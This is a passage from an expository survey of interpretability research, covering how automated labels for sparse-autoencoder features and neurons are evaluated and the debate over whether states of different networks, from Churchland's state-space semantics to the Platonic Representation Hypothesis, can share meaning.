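Half the excerpts in such a test activate the feature, but in ordinary text the share is far smaller. Suppose that a feature fires on one token in a thousand, and that its label gives the right answer for 95% of firing tokens and 95% of the others. A million tokens would then divide like this:

| | Label predicts firing | Label predicts no firing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
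| Feature fires | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. Here it is 950 out of 50,900, or about 2%. In a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens, the same label would have a precision of 95%. The general formula is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *e*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, *r* is the share of those that the label catches, and *e* is the error rate on all other tokens. When *p* is this small, even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct predictions. To reach a precision of 50%, the label in the example would need an error rate below 0.1%. Fifty random negatives can't establish that. A label with an error rate of 1% would get all 50 right about 60% of the time, yet its precision in ordinary text would be only 9%.

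Most errors on ordinary text, however, fall on near misses, because unrelated text such as a recipe is easy to tell apart from a delay. Suppose that the delay latent fires on 1,000 of a million tokens and that another 2,000 are near misses, such as cancelled concerts and meetings moved forward. Suppose also that two labels both cover every token on which the latent fires and cause no errors on unrelated text. The judge wrongly accepts every near miss with the broader label, but only a tenth of them with the narrower one.

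| | "Disruptions and changes to planned events" | "An event happening later than planned" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 50 random negatives | usually 100% | usually 100% |
| Accuracy with 50 near misses as negatives | 50% | 95% |
| Precision over the million tokens | 33% | 83% |

About nine times out of ten, a sample of fifty random negatives contains no near misses, so the first test can seldom distinguish between the labels. Testing on near misses, also called hard negatives, distinguishes them immediately. But precision also depends on how common near misses are, so accuracy on hard negatives doesn't measure it either.

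### Labels tested on text written for them

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues) found the same weakness in simulation. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of what the label covers is wrong. But five random excerpts will almost never mention 2001, so the label can still get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the 1,700 best labels from 2023 in two ways. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered those tokens. Average precision was 0.64, and average recall, the share of firing tokens that the label covered, was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired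 on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

These labels did better than labels assigned to random neurons, which scored zero. The recall test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero, however weak. Among the 300 labels, the simulation score barely correlated with performance on the new test (−0.1), although a correlation is hard to detect when all the simulation scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

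Some labels were also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of the labels in the whole collection contain the words "related to". One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark would count.

A second experiment tested whether the model used the labelled neurons. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter replaces the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests like this on groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, times and places. Picking neurons by their labels worked about as well as picking them at random, except for numbers. Picking neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the layers contained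 neurons that affected the model's answers, but the labels did not identify them well.

Changing a single neuron did not have the expected effect in any task. Part of the failure may therefore come from treating one neuron as the unit, which would make any label for it look bad. The experiments also tested only one set of GPT-4 labels for one old model, so their percentages don't apply to newer labels or to latents.

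### Sensitivity

If a feature does not fire on text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the feature is unreliable. To separate these explanations, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They collected 15 excerpts that activated a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires. Adding the label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

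A feature could also get a low score because the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared generated texts with real excerpts without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of excerpts that did activate it.

In a dictionary of about one million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth. Such features would be unreliable for detecting what their labels describe, even if the labels fit the recorded excerpts well.

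Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those of one million. It also fell with size in Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption but evidently don't remove every cause of missed cases. Allowing more latents to be active raised sensitivity.

Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired often enough to provide 15 excerpts and still fired when the excerpts were shortened. This excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, so the averages are weak evidence about rare features or those that depend on long passages. A high score can also hide a systematic exception. For example, the absorbed latent in Gemma 2 2B for words that begin with S fails on "short", but a test on ten new texts containing S words may not include that word.

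### Four measures instead of one

A label can be too narrow, too broad or wrong about the feature's effect, and a single score does not show which. *FADE* (2025) therefore combines four measures. The procedures below follow the version of FADE that Boggust and colleagues used to compare their structured labels with labels in ordinary prose.

| Measure | Procedure | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
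| Clarity | Generate text from the label and compare the feature's activations on it with those on random text | The label does not lead to text that activates the feature |
| Responsiveness | Have a judge rate existing texts for fit, then check whether the feature responds to those that fit | The label is too broad, or the feature misses cases |
| Purity | Use the same ratings to check whether the texts that activate the feature are the ones that fit | The feature also fires on other things |
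| Faithfulness | Amplify the feature while the model writes, then have the judge rate whether the result fits | The label does not describe the feature's effect |

For the delay latent, the label "delays to public transport" would have high clarity, because text about late trains activates the latent, but low purity, because text about postponed weddings activates it too. "Disruptions and changes to planned events" would have high purity but lower responsiveness. An average of the measures would hide that the first label is too narrow and the second too broad. For responsiveness and purity, the judge rates each text 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers discard the texts rated 1. This removes doubtful cases, but it may also remove some of the most informative near misses.

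One kind of score cannot replace another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted simulation to image models by dividing each picture into patches and captioning every patch. The judge then predicted a latent's activation on each patch from that patch's caption. The scores did not correlate with established measures of sparse autoencoder quality, and those measures did not correlate with one another.

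### Tests without a label

A low score may also mean that the explainer failed to describe a feature that has a clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem with intruder detection. The evaluator sees five excerpts, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the fifth, which activates a different latent. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

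The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.85), though its scores tended to be lower. A faster test, which only uses a small embedding model to measure how similar the excerpts are, agreed much less with the human results.

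In a variant of the task, all five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its range of activation strengths. With four excerpts from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. Many latents therefore mean something different, or at least less definite, when they fire weakly. A label based on the strongest examples can score well on a test that uses strong examples but describe the weak ones badly.

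Intruder detection shows that the excerpts share something an evaluator can recognise, but not what that is or whether excerpts from another source would share it.

### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the corpus. Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT responded most strongly to three quite different kinds of sentence:

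- Among questions from the website Quora, it preferred those about the meaning of songs.
- Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences gave the dates of historical events.
- In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Each list alone would support a confident label. To see how common this was, the researchers took about 625,000 sentences from four corpora and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained a direction's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets. Across the four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

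The layout of BERT's activation space helps explain this. Sentences from different corpora occupy largely separate regions, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. Suppose that in one corpus questions about songs lie near (3, 9) and questions about mathematics near (1, 8), while in another, dated events lie near (4, −7) and biology near (2, −9). Along the direction (1, 0), questions about songs score highest in the first corpus and dated events score highest in the second. Each list of top sentences is coherent because the sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster, but the direction represents neither topic.

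Not every pattern was local, as some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. This happened for roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections.

Testing a label on fresh text from the same corpus would not expose the illusion, because the new top sentences would show the same pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora. Sparse latents may be less prone to the problem than BERT's neurons, because they are inactive on most text. The average score of Paulo and colleagues' labels hardly changed with the corpus, but individual latents might still have received different labels.

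### Whose fault is a bad label?

A bad label may result from a problem with the explainer that wrote it or with the feature itself. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool that helps people distinguish these cases. They collected labels from three explainers for 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 9B and scored each label by fuzzing, detection and its similarity to the excerpts. Three experts then examined a sample of latents, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to the rest.

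The experts considered 45% to 51% of the latents well explained. They judged another 43% to 46% to have noisy activations, meaning that the excerpts had no coherent pattern for any explainer to find. The explainers had missed a pattern in spelling or context for only 5% to 9%. If these proportions are right, better explainers would help with few of the failures, and most would require a better sparse autoencoder.

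The proportions are rough because the classifier's judgments were poor. On a reference set of 233 latents, it scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the experts' manual judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The reference set reflects the opinion of one of the researchers, who consulted a language model.

On the same set, Kim and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a rule based only on scores. The rule classified 58% of the noisy latents as well explained and only 10% as noisy. This is partly because the cut-off was an average score of 0.35, on scales where guessing gives 0.5. A stricter rule might have accepted fewer noisy latents, but it would probably also have rejected some good ones.

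Some faults became visible only when latents were compared. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated another latent. Each label looked accurate on its own, but comparing the two latents showed that the boundary between them was arbitrary.

### Good labels for random networks

A label score that measures what a network has learned should drop sharply when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, tested the labels by fuzzing, and scored the results by AUROC. This is the probability that a judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one,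 so 0.5 is chance.

In Pythia 6.9B, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained network scored higher. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

The labels for the random networks could still be accurate. A random network turns the same word into similar vectors, so a latent can fire reliably on one word, and a label that names that word is correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, as one would expect if later latents are more abstract, but not in the random networks.

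This makes a high average score weaker evidence that an autoencoder has found what the network learned in training. It does not affect the evidence that a particular label describes a particular trigger. Other measures, including entropy and seed stability, can distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this for seed stability in a test on a random GPT-2.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their three baselines had different restrictions:

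- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training.
- A soft-frozen decoder may adjust each direction, but has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version had a label score of 0.87, close to the ordinary autoencoder's 0.90. The two also scored similarly at classifying text with a single latent (0.69 and 0.72) and at changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone (0.73 and 0.72). The stricter baselines did worse. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7, and a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts.

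These results do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones. The soft-frozen limit leaves room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start. The encoder was also free to learn, and a label score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The drop with a frozen encoder suggests that learning when to fire matters a great deal.

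The experiment shows that good scores don't guarantee that a dictionary's directions are right, but not that the directions in ordinary dictionaries are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders. They also tested the labels against only random negatives, so a harder test might have shown a clearer difference between the dictionaries.

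Scores based on switching latents off have a similar weakness. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much removing each one increased the model's prediction error. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart after the autoencoder was retrained with another seed. In such models, one direction accounts for more than 90% of the variation in the activation vectors, and each retrained autoencoder represents it with a different group of latents.

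Suppose that the dominant part of a vector is (8, 0), and that two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) rebuild it, each with an activation of 5. Their second components cancel. Removing the second latent leaves (4, 3), which has only half of the dominant part and a second component of 3 that the original lacked. In four models, the disturbance outside the dominant direction accounted for at least 88% of the damage from removing latents. A latent can therefore look essential because it cancels errors from other latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, most of the top 50 latents in the affected models did reappear with other seeds. Two Gemma 2 models, where that direction is weaker, did not have the problem even without this step.

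### Detecting a concept without steering towards it

A label that passes every test of what activates a feature may still be misleading about what the feature does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separately measured what activates a latent and what it does, using latents in Gemma 2. They first listed the 20 tokens that each latent promotes most, using the same calculation as VocabProj.

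The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and calculated

*P* = (1 − *rank* / *vocabulary size*) × *probability*

The output score is how much the amplification increases *P*. If the amplification makes "hair" the most likely next token, raising its probability from almost zero to 0.81, the score is about 0.81.

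One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

"The word 'primary'" correctly labels what triggers the first latent, but "the previous word was 'primary'" better describes its function. Later layers use the latent as information about what the model has read, which helps them predict what comes next. Amplifying it to make the model write about primaries would fail, even though the latent was having its usual effect.

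Few latents scored high on both measures. Input scores were highest in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. A low output score means only that a latent does not promote the tokens on its own list. It can still affect the output, as the "primary" latent clearly did by promoting "school".

Choosing latents by output score improved steering. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, combines ratings of whether the text contains the intended concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

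| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, as Arad and colleagues measured without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues correctly describe the gain as twofold to threefold over the original results, but compared with their own unfiltered measurements, the score rose by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose latents failed the filter, so they don't show that those concepts became easier to steer towards.

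Activation statistics are also an incomplete guide to a latent's effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activations best track a behaviour are not reliably the best ones for producing it. Latents whose directions resemble a probe for the behaviour often steer about as well, perhaps because splitting has divided one concept among several latents. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the crowding of other directions around a latent partly predicts how strongly one has to amplify it. This relationship was weaker in deep layers, and in Qwen3-8B crowding predicted only whether a latent could steer the model at all, so experimenting on the latent itself is still the surest test.

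## Can states of two different networks mean the same thing?

A feature can have a well-tested label in one network even if no state of any other network means the same thing. To find out whether another network has a state with the same meaning, researchers have to compare states made of different neurons with different weights. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that Churchland's state-space semantics offered no way to make this comparison.

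### The challenge of 1992

In Churchland's early theory, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in activation space. This works only if both positions are in the same space. Suppose a network represents a face as (0.8, 0.3), where the first number stands for nose width and the second for the distance between the eyes. Another network's vector (0.8, 0.3) represents the same kind of face only if its two numbers stand for the same two properties. But the theory was meant to answer this kind of question, about whether two things mean the same, so Fodor and Lepore called the difficulty "the old semantic identity problem back again".

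Fodor and Lepore also objected to holism, the view that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. If holism were true, what people mean by "dog" would depend on what they mean by "lightbulb", and any difference between two minds would affect every concept they have. Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication and language learning impossible.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that a state's meaning depends on its relations to other states, but they argued that one can tell whether two spaces contain the same relations.

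### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Their solution was to ignore the dimensions and compare distances. One presents the same *m* inputs to both networks and measures the distance between every two activation vectors in each hidden layer. This gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances per network. The similarity of the two spaces is the correlation between the two lists of distances, *a* and *b*:

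*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²)

Here *ā* and *b̄* are the average distances. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a space leaves its distances unchanged, and enlarging it doesn't affect the correlation. The networks can also have different numbers of neurons.

The following example uses three invented networks and four colours.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
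|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Light red | (0, 3) | (1, 1, 7) | (4, 0) |
| Dark blue | (4, 0) | (9, 1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Light blue | (4, 3) | (9, 1, 7) | (4, 3) |

Four inputs form six pairs. Starting with the dark red and light red pair, the distances are 3, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 3 in network A, and 6, 8, 10, 10, 8 and 6 in network B. Every distance in B is twice the one in A, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though B has an extra neuron.

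In network C, the distances are 4, 3, 5, 5, 3 and 4. The average is 4 in both A and C, and the deviations from it are −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 in A and 0, −1, 1, 1, −1, 0 in C. The products of the paired deviations add up to 2 and the squares in each list add up to 4, so the correlation is 2/4, or 0.5. The two reds are closest together in A, while the two dark colours are closest together in C. So the correlation can be 0.5 even when every input has a different nearest neighbour in the two networks.

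### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had three hidden neurons. To imitate species with different sense organs, they presented the samples in four encodings:

- The "real" encoding gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths.
- The binary encoding wrote the same 12 values as 96 binary digits.
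- The Gaussian encoding turned each value into a bump of activity across five input units.
- The sequential encoding gave only the three digits of the sample's serial number.

They trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights. All correlations between the hidden layers were above 0.87 within each encoding and above 0.8 across the first three encodings. Networks trained on serial numbers agreed somewhat less with the others.

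In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation was 0.934 within both the real encoding and a version of the sequential encoding. Between the two encodings, it was only about 0.3. They thought shorter training was probably the reason.

Some agreement across encodings is expected, because three of them contain the same measurements. The real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The hidden layers still differed from the inputs, with an average correlation of 0.23 between them and the real inputs in the second experiment.

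The serial numbers are a harder test, since they contain no measurements of light. They are related to a sample's colour only because the samples were sorted by colour. Agreement was weakest in this case.

All the networks also had to produce the same five outputs. Any network that separates the five colours will place two reds closer together than a red and a green, so two networks could have a high correlation even if they arranged the shades of red differently. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the networks group colours into the same categories than that they arrange the shades within each category in the same way.

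Shea describes an extended version that Laakso and Cottrell published in 2000. They ranked all pairs of samples from closest to farthest and compared the rankings, instead of correlating the distances. Networks with at least three hidden neurons again agreed closely. Training on the same task does not always produce this agreement. Shea cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task arranged their inputs quite differently.

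### Similarity and identity

In 1998, Churchland called this work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similar contents cannot do the work of identical ones, even if someone finds a way to measure the similarity. They gave several reasons:

- **Truth.** "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" expressed only something similar to being dead, the sentence might also be true of Nixon in a coma.
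- **Composition.** People can understand "brown dog" and "brown cat" because "brown" contributes the same meaning to both. Similarity does not carry over from parts to wholes in this way. "Cat" resembles part of the meaning of "the leopard is on the mat", because both are felines. "Leopard" resembles part of the meaning of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because both are dangerous. But no part of the sentence about the explosion resembles "cat".
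- **Explanation.** A person's desire for a diamond and belief about where to find one explain a trip to the jeweller. If the desire is for a diamond and the belief is about imitation diamonds, the explanation fails, however similar the stones are.

Translating between languages raises the same difficulty as composition, because a finite set of rules can translate infinitely many sentences only by building their meanings from parts.

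Fodor and Lepore also accused Churchland of confusing activation space, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties. Laakso and Cottrell's method compares states of neurons, so we need a further argument to show that states with similar positions have similar contents.

In one of their examples, one person's semantic space has dimensions only for hardness, colour and weight. Another person agrees about rocks on all three, but also has a dimension for animacy and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. The two seem to have different concepts of a rock, even though their concepts have the same position on every dimension they share.

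This example is an objection to Churchland's suggestion that one can compare a small space with a larger one by finding the first inside the second. It is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, because the belief about animacy would change the distance between rocks and turtles and so lower the correlation. But the measure does not specify how far the correlation can fall before two people no longer share a concept.

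Shea replies that a network's semantic dimensions are its clusters, not its neurons. Two networks with different numbers of neurons can sort the same inputs into the same clusters, and the clusters can then have exactly the same content, such as "this sound is a vowel". Shea agrees with Fodor and Lepore that similarity of content makes no sense unless identity of content is possible, but on this account it is possible.

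Shea thinks a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is sufficient for shared content if both networks form clusters and were trained to give the same outputs for the same samples. A high score isn't necessary, because two networks can have the same clusters in different arrangements, or share only some of their clusters. The test also compares all the clusters at once, so it cannot match a single cluster in one network with a single cluster in another. The philosopher Calvo Garzón objected that the test fails when states with the same content are arranged differently. Shea accepts this but does not count the arrangement as part of the content.

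This is a good answer to the argument from truth, but it means dropping the idea that distances determine content. In Shea's account, distances only determine which states belong together, and the states' content comes from a relevant property that the inputs share. The argument from composition is also still unanswered, since the contents in Shea's account are complete claims rather than parts that can combine.

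### What distances leave open

Laakso and Cottrell knew which input produced each vector. Without that knowledge, the distances between vectors may not be enough to match the states of two networks, let alone to show what those states mean.

In network A, the four colours are the corners of a rectangle. Swapping the two reds with the two blues, dark with dark and light with light, leaves all six distances between the corners the same. So does swapping light and dark within each hue, or making both swaps. Four of the 24 ways to assign the four labels to the four points fit the distances perfectly, so nobody could tell from the distances alone which points represent the reds.

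A less regular arrangement can solve this problem. Suppose network A also represents purple, at (3, 1). Its distances from dark red, light red, dark blue and light blue are about 3.2, 3.6, 1.4 and 2.2. All four are different, so only one assignment of labels fits. If another network has the same five-point arrangement, we can match all its points to network A's without knowing which inputs produced them.

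The match still would not show that the points represent colours, because five musical notes could have the same pattern of distances. Something other than distance has to connect the space to the world, which is why Churchland's revised theory includes causal relations to the environment. Fodor and Lepore asked why those relations would not then be enough to determine what a state represents. If a state represents redness because red things cause it, another state could represent dogs because dogs cause it, wherever it lies in the space.

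One proposed solution is that the dimensions of a state space stand for sensory properties, and positions in the space determine all other meanings. Fodor and Lepore considered this an implausible form of empiricism. Prinz (2012), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, argued that it was more workable than either side believed, though it raised concerns of its own. He also argued that both sides had been too quick to think they had won the debate.

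If causal relations fix the content of some states, Churchland could still use distances to help identify the content of others. Whether this works in practice depends on how similar the spaces of different models are.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things; in the analogy, images and texts are different shadows of the same world.

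Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. The models in this world learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the best model *f* satisfies

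*f*(*x*) · *f*(*y*) = log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))] + *c*

where *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that *x* and *y* occur together and *c* is a constant. If two observations occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their vectors have a product of log 4 + *c*. Pictures and descriptions of the same two events occur together equally often, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same products, apart from the constant.

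The products also determine the distances, because |*a* − *b*|² = *a* · *a* − 2(*a* · *b*) + *b* · *b*, and the constant cancels. The theorem therefore predicts the kind of agreement that Laakso and Cottrell measured, but not that the models will have the same neurons or dimensions.

The assumption that pictures and descriptions contain the same information is unrealistic. Huh and colleagues mention that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that the idea "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph.

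Huh and colleagues tested real models using mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the *k* closest inputs in each model and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. With *k* = 1, networks A and B in the colour example score 1, and networks A and C score 0. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that performed badly. They also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. They left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

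### Two corrections from 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, because unrelated spaces with many dimensions look somewhat alike by chance when there are few inputs. Another is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which takes 1,024 comparisons for two 32-layer models, and report only the highest score.

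Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that captions no longer belong to their images, and repeats the whole comparison many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and the highest possible score is 1, a raw score *s* becomes

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

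Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

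The agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%, which is a coarse comparison. If a small collection contains only two cars, they will probably be neighbours in both models. In a collection of millions, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model.

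The table shows how the agreement between one vision model (DINOv2) and one language model (OpenLlama) changed with the size of the collection.

| Collection | 1 neighbour | 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 captioned images | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million captioned images | 0.001 | 0.008 |

These scores are far above chance, but very low. In the larger collections, two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models.

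In another test, Koepke and colleagues compared rankings of distances between photographs, much as Laakso and Cottrell had done with colours. The photographs came from ImageNet, a dataset sorted into object classes. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100–250 words. The agreement was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns of variation in each space, and 0.55 when they included the rest.

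They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, when they compared distances only between photographs of the same class, the agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of that between vision models, so the models also share a fair amount of structure within classes. The gap between the two levels of agreement is largest when the comparison includes all distances at once.

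Whether states of two different networks can mean the same thing depends partly on the theory of content. On Shea's theory, a vision model and a language model could both represent that something is a car, even if they differ in which cars they represent as most alike. But if a state's content depends on its exact distances to all the other states in its model, almost no state of one model has the same content as any state of the other.

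### Translation without paired examples

Agreement is much closer between models that process only text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested whether they could match the spaces of two embedding models without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. Their method, vec2vec, receives one set of vectors from each model, produced from different texts. It learns to translate vectors into a shared space and from there into either model's space. Training rewards four things:

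- Translated vectors should look like real vectors from the target model, as judged by another network that tries to tell them apart.
- A vector should be recoverable after a trip to the shared space and back.
- It should also be recoverable after translation into the other model's space and back.
- The products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

The last requirement resembles Laakso and Cottrell's criterion, but it is a training goal rather than a test. Jha and colleagues tried leaving it out for only one pair of models, and the share of texts they matched correctly fell from 91% to zero.

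Vec2vec was trained on one million texts per model, then used to translate the vectors of new texts. The closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector was the correct one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Some of the models had a common ancestor, and their vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. The other pairs are better evidence of shared meaning, because without translation their matches were no better than chance.

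These results show that the arrangement of vectors in real text models can be irregular enough to match vectors across models by their relations alone. But on medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, was never more than 72% accurate and sometimes failed almost completely. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Both sets of texts came from the same source, which probably made the arrangements of their vectors easier to match.

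Cosine similarity was a poor measure of whether a method found the correct matches. For one pair of models, a comparison method that found almost none still had an average similarity of 0.85, possibly because all the vectors shared a large component.

Jha and colleagues used translated vectors to recover information from emails, such as names and dates. This worked because they could interpret vectors in the second model's space. They used the relations between vectors to find which states corresponded, and the second model to connect those states to texts.

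### From whole spaces to single features

If the distances between corresponding points are exactly the same in two spaces, one space is a rotated, mirrored or shifted copy of the other. Every direction in one space then has a counterpart in the other, but the matching distances do not show which directions are features. The two teams that decomposed the invented layer for "king" and "queen" started from identical activation vectors, which would get a perfect score in any comparison of spaces, yet they found different features.

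*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that methods that use dictionaries to look for shared concepts also assume the underlying representation is sparse, meaning that only a few concepts are active for each input. Shared geometry alone does not guarantee sparsity.

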